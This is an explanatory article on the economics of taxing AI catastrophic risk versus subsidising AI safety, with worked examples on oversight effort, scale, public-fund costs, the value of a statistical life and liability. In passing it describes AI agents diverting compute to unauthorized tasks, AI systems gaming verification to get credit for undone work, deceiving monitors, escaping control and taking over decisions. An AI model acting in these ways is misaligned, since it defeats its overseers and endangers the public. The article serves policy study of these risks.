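# Taxes on AI Risk versus Subsidies for AI Safety

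## What problem are the tax and the subsidy meant to solve?

Taxes on AI risk and subsidies for AI safety are two ways for a government to change how companies build the most capable AI systems. A risk tax raises the cost of activities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful system or giving someone the means to make a biological weapon. A safety subsidy is a government grant, tax credit or matching payment that lowers a developer's cost of making such a catastrophe less likely. Both address the same problem, which is that the developer keeps the profit from building faster, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say. Economists have studied this kind of problem for about a century, mostly in the case of pollution, and people arguing about AI rely heavily on that work.

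### Smoke and Pigou's rule

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the usual example. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou wrote that smoke in a large town damaged buildings and vegetables and made residents spend more on laundry, cleaning and artificial light. The factory's owner pays for coal and wages but not for the damage and extra spending that the smoke causes. The owner therefore makes more smoke than they would if they had to pay for both, and has little reason to buy a cleaner furnace.

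Pigou proposed that the state close the gap with "bounties and taxes". Helbling gives the modern version of the rule in *Externalities*, an introduction for the International Monetary Fund. The state should charge polluters the cost of the harm they do to others, and pay those who benefit others the value of that benefit. Both amounts are marginal, meaning they apply to one more unit of the activity, not the total.

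Suppose that one more tonne of output earns a factory owner £10, but its smoke does £15 of damage to the neighbours. Without a tax, the owner produces it. A £15 tax on the smoke turns the profit into a £5 loss, so the owner stops, unless a filter can prevent the damage for £6. The owner then fits the filter, owes no tax and keeps £4. This works only if the tax falls on the smoke, because the owner would owe a tax on output with or without the filter. Pigou classed smoke prevention as a benefit to others, noting that money spent on it does more good to the town than to the person who spends it. The same damage can therefore be a reason to tax the smoke or to subsidise the filter.

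Some economists doubt that the state needs either a tax or a subsidy. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the people affected can sometimes strike a bargain themselves. In Helbling's example, a landlord pays the factory to pollute less and recovers the money through higher rents. Such bargains need clear property rights, cheap negotiation and no hidden information, and the risk of an AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the risk as spreading across society and future generations, and people who are not yet born cannot bargain with an AI company.

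### How fast to build, and how much to check

A developer of frontier AI has to decide how fast to build and how much to spend on checking its systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this as a choice about how to divide computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research (which makes systems more powerful) and safety research. The danger at any moment depends on how capable the system is, how quickly capability is rising and how much safety knowledge has built up. Building more slowly gives that knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens exposure to the danger at each level. Delay therefore lowers risk only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure raises it. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level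 to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

A hypothetical example shows how a developer's interest can differ from everyone else's. Suppose that releasing a system a month early is worth $300 million to its developer but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer's owners would bear 1 percent of the loss, they count only $10 million of that harm against the $300 million gain, so they favor the early release. Now suppose that $50 million of extra testing would remove the added risk. The tests would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $10 million, so the developer skips them.

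Pigou's rule puts a price on the part of the harm that the developer ignores. If *b* is the share of the harm that the developer bears, the tax on an action that adds expected harm *H* is (1 − *b*) × *H*, which here is $990 million. With this tax, the developer runs the tests and releases early after all. A subsidy based on the same principle would pay the developer $990 million for removing the risk, although anything above $40 million would be enough to get the tests done here.

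The developer's own 1 percent share of the loss makes this different from the smoke case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the ordinary externality, where a third party bears all the harm, with an AI catastrophe that also hits the companies competing to build the technology. Gan makes a similar assumption and finds that each company still counts only its own share of the loss. But Gan's comparison includes only the companies' own stakes. Including everyone else's losses would widen the gap between private and public interest, while customers' gains from faster progress would narrow it.

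Customers give developers another reason to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on an AI system and bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. The model leaves out catastrophic risk. Customers are least likely to pay to reduce that risk, because any one buyer's purchase barely changes the danger that buyer faces. Developers therefore have reason to spend something on safety without a tax or subsidy, but less than the public would want.

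### Safety knowledge as a benefit to others

Harm from risky development is one external effect, and the benefit to others from safety knowledge is another. When a developer works out how to test a system for deception, or how to use a weaker, trusted model to screen a stronger one's output, its competitors can use the method too. Pigou considered research and invention the most important case of such benefits, because inventors often cannot patent an improvement or keep it secret, and the reward soon passes to the public through lower prices.

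*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the point to AI. Safety research consists mainly of ideas, not equipment, and economists find that ideas spill over to others more often than other assets do. Exploratory work also has large upfront costs. The paper concludes that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply. This is an inference from research in other fields, not a measurement of how much safety research is missing.

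Even a correctly set tax on risk can give developers too little reason to fund safety research that also benefits their rivals. Suppose three developers each pay such a tax. One of them could spend $200 million to find a testing method that would lower the expected harm from each company's systems by $100 million. The research is worth doing because it would prevent $300 million of expected harm. But the developer's own tax bill would fall by only $100 million, with the rest of the savings going to its two rivals, so it does not do the research. A subsidy can make up the difference, which is why a government might sensibly tax risk and subsidize safety research at the same time.

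The inventor of a safety method could license it to rivals, since the tax gives them a reason to want it. If patents fully protected such methods, the tax alone might be enough. But Helbling notes that property rights are hard to define for basic research, and a licence fee would also discourage some developers from using a method that everyone else wants them to use.

The argument that safety work teaches other developers something does not justify subsidizing all safety spending, either. A reviewer who spends an hour reading one system's output may make the public safer without teaching other developers anything. If the tax already charges the system's developer for the risk, there is little left for a subsidy to correct. The case for subsidizing research that others can reuse is much stronger.

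### What oversight consists of

Much of this spending goes on oversight inputs: human reviewers, AI models that assist or replace them, and the compute and tools they use. During training, people write example answers and rank the system's attempts, and developers use the rankings to train it further. Before release, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. After release, filters screen users' requests and the system's replies, and monitors check accounts for signs of misuse. Other monitors check the system's written reasoning or internal computations for signs of deception. People then review some of what these tools flag.

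None of these safeguards is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, but notes that they need extra compute and are still vulnerable to some attacks. It also finds that current methods for monitoring internal computations are not robust. Developers may therefore need several layers of safeguards at once, each of which adds to their costs.

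Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, roughly estimated these costs in an essay from the winter of 2022–23, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike guessed that the labour, software and compute for this training cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, and Leike thought that existing data and code had since cut the time for a good model to three months. A safer model may also need more compute after release. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unsafe counterpart, it needs 100 percent more compute for every request.

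Those figures are old and are a poor guide to present budgets. The 5 percent of compute that Gan's model gives to safety research is an assumption, not a number from any company's accounts. Leike's account of how the costs behave has held up better. Most of the development cost did not depend on the size of the model, but a filter runs on every request, so its cost grows with use. Leike also expected that people would struggle to judge the work of more capable systems and would need AI assistance. As that happens, oversight spending moves from wages to compute.

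### The alignment tax is not a levy

AI researchers call such costs the alignment tax, though no government collects it. The term means the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some papers use "safety tax" instead, including *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

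This cost varies widely and can be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which had extra training to follow instructions, to base models of similar size, because a model that follows instructions is easier to use. Jensen and colleagues similarly argue that few people would buy unsafe self-driving cars. But some safeguards may put customers off. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, although Leike cautioned that the products differed in other ways too. Public policy has the largest role where safety has a cost and customers do not notice the added safety.

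*Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, sets out Christiano's two responses: persuade developers and governments to pay the cost, or do research that reduces it. The policies compared here match these responses fairly well. A subsidy for oversight pays part of the alignment tax on the developer's behalf, and a subsidy for research can lower it for everyone. A risk tax leaves the alignment tax unchanged but makes refusing to pay it more expensive.

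### Corrective taxes and other taxes on AI

Many proposals to tax AI have a different aim. Faivre and Cen separate three reasons for such a tax: to discourage harmful activity, to distribute AI's gains and costs, and to fund public oversight. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time levy on AI companies' stock to seed a public wealth fund. The levy might be a good idea, but it would not reward a developer for running more safety tests. An ordinary tax on profits would not do so either, because it takes the same share of profits however careful the company was.

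The rate of a corrective tax, by contrast, is based on the harm that one more unit of the activity does. If developers avoid the tax by building more safely, it has succeeded even though receipts fall. The same fall would be a failure for a tax meant to pay for public services. A corrective tax can still help pay for those services, since it brings in money as long as some risk remains. Even modest receipts could matter to oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress set aside at most $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI body, in the 2026 budget.

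### Grounds for choosing

Either a tax or a subsidy could persuade the developer in the earlier example to run its $50 million of tests, so the choice between them has to depend on more than whether those tests are run. It depends partly on effort, meaning how much extra checking a developer does in response to each policy. It also depends on scale, because a policy can make developers more careful with each system and still lead to more systems, or more powerful ones.

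A tax also requires a measure of risk or a proxy for it, such as compute, while a subsidy requires a measure of safety work. Companies can try to exploit either policy, by lobbying for exemptions from the tax or by reporting ordinary spending as safety work. Developers may pass the tax on to their customers, while the subsidy is funded by taxpayers, who are also among the people at risk.

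## Do a tax on risk and a subsidy for safety have the same effect?

If the amount of AI development were fixed, a tax on risk and a subsidy for safety could make developers equally careful. With a tax of $1 per dollar of expected harm, or a subsidy of $1 per dollar of harm prevented, preventing a dollar of harm is worth $1 to a developer, so it makes sense to keep adding oversight until preventing another dollar of harm costs $1. But developers also choose how much to build, and the two policies usually push that choice in opposite directions, because the tax makes building more expensive and the subsidy makes it more profitable.

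### The same incentive for one more unit of effort

*A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) works through the case of pollution. Suppose a government offers a factory a fixed sum for each tonne of emissions it cuts below its past level. The factory then loses that payment on every tonne it still emits. If the payment equals the tax rate, the factory cuts its emissions as far as it would under the tax, and society as a whole gains the same amount.

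However, the tax raises revenue on every tonne that remains, whereas the subsidy costs the government money for every tonne removed. Factory owners gain twice from the subsidy, because they receive the payments and can charge more for their reduced output. Fullerton compares this to raising crop prices by paying farmers not to produce.

The equivalence assumes that only firms already in the industry can claim the subsidy and that the government can fund it with lump-sum taxes, which do not discourage work or investment. A tax credit for AI oversight would probably meet neither condition, because new developers could claim it too and the government would fund it with ordinary taxes. A developer could also earn more credit by building more AI to oversee.

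### A worked example

In this invented example, whose units are arbitrary, a single developer chooses its scale, *q* (the amount of AI capability it builds and sells), and its oversight effort per unit, *a*. The gross benefit is 20*q* − *q*², so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The developer collects all of this benefit, leaving none for customers. Oversight costs *a*²/2 per unit, so each increase in effort costs more than the last. Each unit does expected harm of 8 − 2*a* to other people. Welfare is the gross benefit minus the total cost of oversight and the total expected harm.

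With no policy, oversight costs the developer money and earns it nothing, so *a* is 0. Another unit of scale brings in 20 − 2*q*, and the developer expands until this reaches zero, at *q* = 10. The gross benefit is 100 and the harm is 80, so welfare is 20.

Now the government charges a tax equal to the harm, 8 − 2*a* per unit. One more unit of effort saves 2 in tax and costs *a*, so the developer stops at *a* = 2. Each unit of scale then costs 2 in oversight and 4 in tax, so the developer expands until another unit brings in only 6, at *q* = 7. Welfare is the gross benefit of 91 minus 14 for oversight and 28 for harm, which is 49. This is the first best, the outcome a fully informed planner would choose, because the developer's costs include all the harm it does.

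A subsidy of 2*a* per unit gives the same incentive for effort. Another unit of effort earns 2 and costs *a*, so the developer again chooses *a* = 2. But it receives 4 per unit for oversight that costs 2, and because of this profit it keeps building after customers would no longer pay for more. It stops at *q* = 11. The gross benefit is 99, oversight costs 22 and the harm is 44, so welfare is 33. The government pays 44 in subsidies.

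A simpler tax would charge a flat 8 per unit. Oversight would not reduce the bill, so *a* would be 0. The developer would expand until another unit brought in 8, at *q* = 6. The gross benefit would be 84 and the harm 48, leaving welfare of 36.

| Policy | Effort per unit | Scale | Developer's profit | Government's balance | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
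| Tax equal to the harm | 2 | 7 | 49 | +28 | 28 | 49 |
| Subsidy of 2*a* per unit | 2 | 11 | 121 | −44 | 44 | 33 |
| Flat tax of 8 per unit | 0 | 6 | 36 | +48 | 48 | 36 |
| Payment for cutting total harm below 80 | 2 | 7 | 129 | −52 | 28 | 49 |

The subsidy of 2*a* is equivalent to charging the full tax on harm and then paying back 8 for every unit built. This rebate raises the scale from 7 to 11. The four extra units are worth less than the oversight and harm they involve, so they reduce welfare by 16, which is the entire difference between the two policies.

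The last row shows Fullerton's kind of subsidy, which pays the developer for cutting its total harm below the original 80. Building another unit would cost the developer 4 in lost payments, the same amount it would pay in tax, so effort, scale and welfare are the same as under the tax. But the public pays the developer 52, partly for building less AI. The government would also have to know how much the developer would have built without the subsidy, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate that amount.

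### Taxing scale alone

*Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) explains that an emissions tax reduces pollution by making firms sell less and pollute less per unit sold. A tax on AI harm similarly reduces scale and increases care. The flat tax affects only scale, while the subsidy increases care but also increases scale instead of reducing it.

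A tax on compute would work much like the flat tax if it ignored how carefully developers used the compute. Faivre and Cen illustrate a corrective tax on AI with a supply-and-demand diagram in which the quantity of AI activity falls, but such a diagram cannot show developers becoming more careful. Some American environmental taxes have the same weakness as the tax on factory output. Fullerton notes that they apply to all purchases of petroleum or chemicals, so they give buyers no reason to turn less of what they buy into waste.

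In the worked example, welfare is slightly higher under the flat tax than under the subsidy. If each unit of effort prevented 2.3 units of harm instead of 2, and the subsidy rate rose to match, welfare under the subsidy would be 37.6.

A more detailed model gives some support to a charge on scale. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorized tasks. The more they divert, the more likely an economy-wide loss becomes. In the one-sector version, firms install too much capacity under certain conditions. In the paper's numerical example, the best level of capacity is 14 percent below the market level.

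With two sectors, the result depends on where the charge falls. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 percent in the second. A small charge on the first sector raises welfare. A charge on the second lowers it, because expansion in the second sector makes the first sector's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which leads agents in the first sector to do more useful work. A small charge on both sectors raises welfare in all 27 variations that Pinter tried, but a charge equal to 10 percent of the average cost of installing another unit of capacity is worth only as much as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption.

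### Profits and new entrants

The subsidy of 2*a* raises the developer's profit from 100 to 121. Suppose a second developer could pay 110 to enter a separate market with the same costs and benefits. With no policy, it would earn 100 and stay out. With the subsidy, it enters, and each of the two developers does harm of 44. Total harm rises from 80 to 88, even though harm per unit is half what it was. Under the tax on harm, the second developer would earn 49 and stay out.

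The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates were the first to recognize this problem with pollution subsidies. Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* quotes their warning that a subsidy may reduce each firm's emissions yet "increase the emissions of the industry". Kohn explains how this happens in an industry where competition has driven profits to zero and every unit of output causes the same emissions. Each firm cuts its output to collect the subsidy. The payments are worth more than the sales it gives up, and the resulting profit attracts new firms.

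Firms keep entering until the price falls enough to eliminate those profits. The new price must be lower than the old one, because at a higher price some firms could turn down the subsidy, produce more and still make money. Customers buy more at the lower price. Production is no cleaner than before, so total emissions rise.

The result does not hold in every industry. Kohn reports simulations by the economist Mestelman in which total emissions fell, either because firms polluted less per unit as they cut output or because entry drove up the cost of scarce managers. Kohn adds another exception, for equipment that makes production cleaner. AI oversight is more like this equipment, since it reduces the harm from each unit. The chips and researchers that frontier developers need are also scarce and expensive, much like the managers in Mestelman's simulations. A subsidy might therefore create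 few new frontier developers, and the larger danger is probably that existing ones would expand.

### The cost of public money

Most taxes discourage some work, investment or spending, so raising a dollar for a subsidy can cost society more than a dollar. If the extra cost is 30 cents per dollar raised, the 44 spent on the subsidy in the worked example costs society another 13.2. Welfare under the subsidy then falls from 33 to 19.8, just below the 20 that society gets by doing nothing.

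The 30 cents is more a convention than a measurement. Finkelstein and Hendren (2020), in *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference*, call it a "smudge factor" and joke that pessimists use 50 cents. *Circular A-94*, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in 1992, recommends 25 cents. The office's director restored this guidance in April 2025 and revoked the 2023 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Johansson and Kriström, in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, recount an early estimate by the economist William Vickrey that using city taxes to cover the New York subway's deficit would cost 130 cents per dollar. But they also find cases where a dollar of public money costs society less than a dollar. Bastani (2023), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, says scholars have no consensus on how to define or measure this cost.

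The disagreement matters here because the subsidy yields the same welfare as doing nothing at about 29.5 cents. Its welfare is 22 at 25 cents and 11 at 50 cents. Finkelstein and Hendren prefer to compare what a policy is worth to the people it affects with its net cost to the government. By that measure, the subsidy provides benefits of 57 for public spending of 44, or about $1.30 per dollar, but only 36 of the 57 is reduced harm. The other 21 is extra profit for the developer.

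A smaller subsidy would do better. At the full rate, the developer receives 44 for oversight that costs it 22. At half that rate, effort falls from 2 to 1, but public spending falls to about 10. Welfare is then about 30 after counting the extra 30 cents per dollar. This is well below the 49 from the tax on harm, but much better than doing nothing.

A tax can have a further advantage if the government uses the revenue to reduce other taxes. In the example, if those other taxes cost society an extra 30 cents per dollar raised, replacing 28 of their revenue would save another 8.4. Higher prices for AI services might also discourage work and investment, which could offset part of that gain.

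### Safety work with a fixed cost

In the worked example, oversight adds the same cost to every unit, like a filter that runs on each request. Other safety work, such as research or collecting training data, has a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how widely the developer sells the system. A subsidy is more attractive for this kind of work, because the government can fund it without paying the developer more for each unit it builds.

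Suppose that oversight costs 5*a*² in total, whatever the scale, which is the same cost as before at a scale of 10. A subsidy of 20*a*, the value of the harm that effort prevents at that scale, again leads the developer to choose effort of 2. The developer earns no extra subsidy by building more, so scale stays at 10 and welfare is 40. A tax equal to the harm gives a scale of 7.5, effort of 1.5 and welfare of 45. Effort is lower under the tax because the developer builds less, so each improvement in safety applies to fewer units.

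The tax's advantage has therefore shrunk from 16 to 5, before counting the cost of public money. That cost depends on how the government designs the subsidy. Paying 20*a* costs the government 40, although the developer spends only 20 on oversight. If the government could instead require effort of 2 and reimburse the actual cost, it would pay 20, and welfare would be 34 after subtracting the extra 30 cents per dollar of public money. The developer's profit would stay at 100, so the subsidy would not attract the newcomer described earlier.

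*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* treats safety spending as a fixed cost, mainly for collecting data and training on it. In that model, a suitably targeted subsidy increases both safety investment and profits, while fines for accidents increase investment but reduce profits. A subsidy for fixed costs can still lead to more use of AI, because a safer system lowers accident costs for the businesses that build on it, so they produce more.

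### Safety knowledge that developers share

Shared knowledge further strengthens the case for a subsidy. Suppose three developers serve separate markets like the one in the worked example, with no tax and no oversight of individual units. A research project costing 30 would reduce each developer's harm per unit from 8 to 6. No developer would fund it, because none bears the harm. If the government paid for the research and shared the results, total harm would fall from 240 to 180. The scale of development would stay the same, because no developer would receive more money for building more. The project would prevent harm of 60 at a cost of 39, including the extra cost of public money.

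A tax equal to the harm would discourage excessive building but would not get this research done. As with the shared testing method described earlier, most of the savings would go to the other developers. Each developer would gain only 13, less than half the cost of the research.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds a similar problem between an AI company and its business customers. The company's safety work benefits every business that uses its model, and together those businesses might be willing to pay for more of it. But each negotiates its own access fee, so the company may not collect that money and may invest too little in safety. A subsidy to the company could help, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the businesses that benefit.

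### Oversight that achieves little

A subsidy is much less useful when oversight barely reduces harm. Suppose each unit of effort in the original example prevents only 0.5 of harm instead of 2, and the government adjusts its rates to match. Welfare is 20 if the government does nothing. The tax on harm raises it to 36.8, almost entirely by reducing scale, and the flat tax raises it to 36. The subsidy raises it only to 20.8, and the cost of public money cancels that gain.

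The subsidy can do worse if the government overestimates how well oversight works. If each unit of effort prevents only 0.25 of harm but the government still pays 2 for it, the developer chooses the same effort of 2 and scale of 11 as before. Total harm is then 82.5, compared with 80 under no policy, even though no new developer has entered. Welfare falls below zero. Limiting scale reduces harm even if oversight fails, so paying for oversight is riskier when nobody knows how much it helps.

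The benefits of effective oversight may also be smaller than expected once the economy adjusts. In Pinter's model, firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an AI agent to get credit for work it has not done. When every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work and firms compete harder for employees. Wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the improvement in the agents' behaviour. More verification with the same computing capacity therefore does not always raise welfare, but moving a little spending from capacity to verification does, because it reduces the risk of a shared loss without reducing useful production.

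## How large would the tax or the subsidy have to be?

To set a tax on AI risk, a government needs to know how much a developer's decision raises the chance of a catastrophe and how much that catastrophe would cost. Economists have a standard way to estimate that cost, because governments already put a price on small risks of death when they write safety and environmental rules. To set a subsidy, a government also needs to know how much risk each dollar of safety spending removes.

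### What avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. This is the total that many people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit the pandemic, though Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier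 paper by Jones and two colleagues found that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

Jones's calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

The $10 million figure comes from risks that kill people one at a time, and losing everyone at once may not equal the sum of the individual losses. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, checks this against spending on asteroid defence. By a generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a death ten years from now.

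Chevalier suggests that spending may also be low because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge and countries wait for others to pay. Only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, so the figure probably reflects underspending more than a low value placed on life. Still, the legislatures that set this spending would also have to approve a tax or subsidy for AI.

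Counting only the value of lives also leaves out some harm. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, mentions catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as an extreme concentration of political power.

### How much Jones's model would spend

People might pay $100,000 each to be rid of a 1 percent risk, but that does not mean spending the money would get rid of it. Jones therefore models a single danger that arrives after ten years, and assumes that spending can remove only part of it. If *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

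δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*g*]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are each one half. Spending a full year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

The model recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives a range from 5.9 to 29.5 percent:

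| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, percent of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk, not 50 percent | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
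| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The recommended amount can be lower when spending is more effective, because less money then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports a more cautious conclusion from Jones, that spending should be at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

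These percentages are much less reliable than the $100,000 figure. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The spending costs about four times what the risk reduction is worth, so it cannot be optimal. The model appears to measure GDP in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which would make safety look about ten times cheaper than it is.

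### Weighing the risk against faster growth

Jones takes the arrival of powerful AI as given. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether it is worth building. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and they split the chance of disaster into four probabilities:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The total risk depends on four probabilities: that such AI arrives, that it then takes over important decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and that its goals are good at first but go wrong later and the AI does not correct them. If the first two are certain and the others are 10 percent each, the total risk is 19 percent.

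Growiec and Prettner then imagine a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone. The economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover, and by 30 percent a year with one if humanity survives. In their baseline, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent.

This threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure as risk aversion. Risk aversion is 1.5 in the baseline. At 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent, and at 2 only about 1 in 87,000. Above 1, consumption can improve a person's well-being only up to a limit, so even enormous wealth cannot make up for a substantial chance of death.

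With growth of 30 percent a year and risk aversion of only 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Growth that fast would return consumption to its starting level in about seven years. With growth of 5 percent, the planner would give up 71 percent. The calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so neither figure shows how much to spend on safety work.

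### From the value of a life to a tax bill

A tax calculation can start from the simpler figure of $10 million per life, which values the lives of 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion. A training run that adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing them all carries $34 billion of expected harm. A run that adds a 1 percent risk carries $34 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

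| Added risk of death | Expected harm per American | Total at $10 million a life | Total at $0.75 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | $340 million | $26 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $3.4 billion | $255 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $34 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion | $26 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $34 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

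The tax would equal almost all of the expected harm, because the developer's owners and staff, who bear the rest, are a tiny fraction of the population. Counting people in other countries would raise the tax further. If each of the world's eight billion lives were valued at only $1 million, a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing everyone would be an expected harm of $80 billion.

The tax is proportional to the added risk. If one expert puts that risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 10,000, the corresponding taxes are $3.4 billion and $340 billion. Giving both experts equal weight leads to a tax of about $172 billion, because the larger estimate dominates the average. Disagreement about the risk is therefore a serious obstacle to setting any rate.

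Setting a tax on a training run requires an estimate of the risk that the run adds, which surveys do not provide. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but those answers cover the technology as a whole.

### When a rival would build the same system

The added risk depends on what would happen if the developer held back. Suppose a company's new system carries a 1 in 100,000 risk, and a rival would otherwise release an equivalent system six months later. Holding back would delay the release of such a system by only six months. If safety research during those months would halve the danger, the early release adds a risk of 1 in 200,000, and the tax should be $17 billion. If the delay would change nothing, the early release adds almost no risk.

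Every developer can make this argument. Gilson reports that Jones imagines each AI lab reasoning that even if it slows down, "whatever happens is going to happen". If a government accepted the argument from both companies in the example, neither would pay, and the public would still face the full risk.

The argument is weaker if the tax covers both companies. A rival that also faced a $34 billion bill might not build the system either, so the first company can't assume that someone else would. The argument still holds for rivals the tax doesn't cover. If there is a 90 percent chance that one of them would build an equally dangerous system at about the same time, the taxed company adds only a tenth of the risk, so the matching tax is $3.4 billion.

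A further objection is that AI risk, unlike pollution, doesn't grow in proportion to the number of companies producing it. A thousand similar cars do about a thousand times the damage of one. But the first company to reach a new level of capability exposes the world to a new danger and shows competitors that it is possible, while the tenth may add little risk. A flat tax on compute would then charge the first company too little and the others too much. A government could instead tax only systems close to or beyond the current frontier, and raise the charge the further a system goes.

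This objection is strongest for the danger that a system escapes human control, since the first system capable of escaping may be enough to cause the harm. It is weaker for misuse. Jones notes that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare. A follower that sells a dangerous capability with weak safeguards, or publishes a model that anyone can download, may give many more people access to that capability than the first developer did. Exempting followers would leave this risk unaddressed.

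### Why the developer would have to pay in advance

A government could avoid estimating probabilities by making the developer pay after a catastrophe, but no company could cover the damages. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how people and firms behave when they cannot fully pay the damages they owe. A firm can lose no more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets.

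Liability would give a company much less incentive than the tax to prevent an AI catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would lose everything if its system killed 340 million people. A 1 in 100,000 chance of that costs the company $10 million in expected damages, while the expected harm is $34 billion. Liability would therefore give it about 0.03 percent of the incentive that the tax would. If the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to award or receive damages.

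Governments often require firms to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance to cover ordinary accidents. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can make firms more careful, but can also keep out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to work well only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. A rule requiring a developer to be able to cover $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred years of US GDP, would exclude every company in the world.

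A tax paid in advance avoids the problem of the developer's limited assets, because it charges for the risk rather than the catastrophe. But if the tax is higher than the profit the developer expects, it works as a ban. A system expected to earn $10 billion can bear the tax only if its added risk is below 1 in 340,000. For a system expected to earn $1 trillion, the limit is 1 in 3,400. Above these limits, the exact rate doesn't matter, because a $40 billion tax and a $400 billion tax would both stop a project expected to earn $10 billion.

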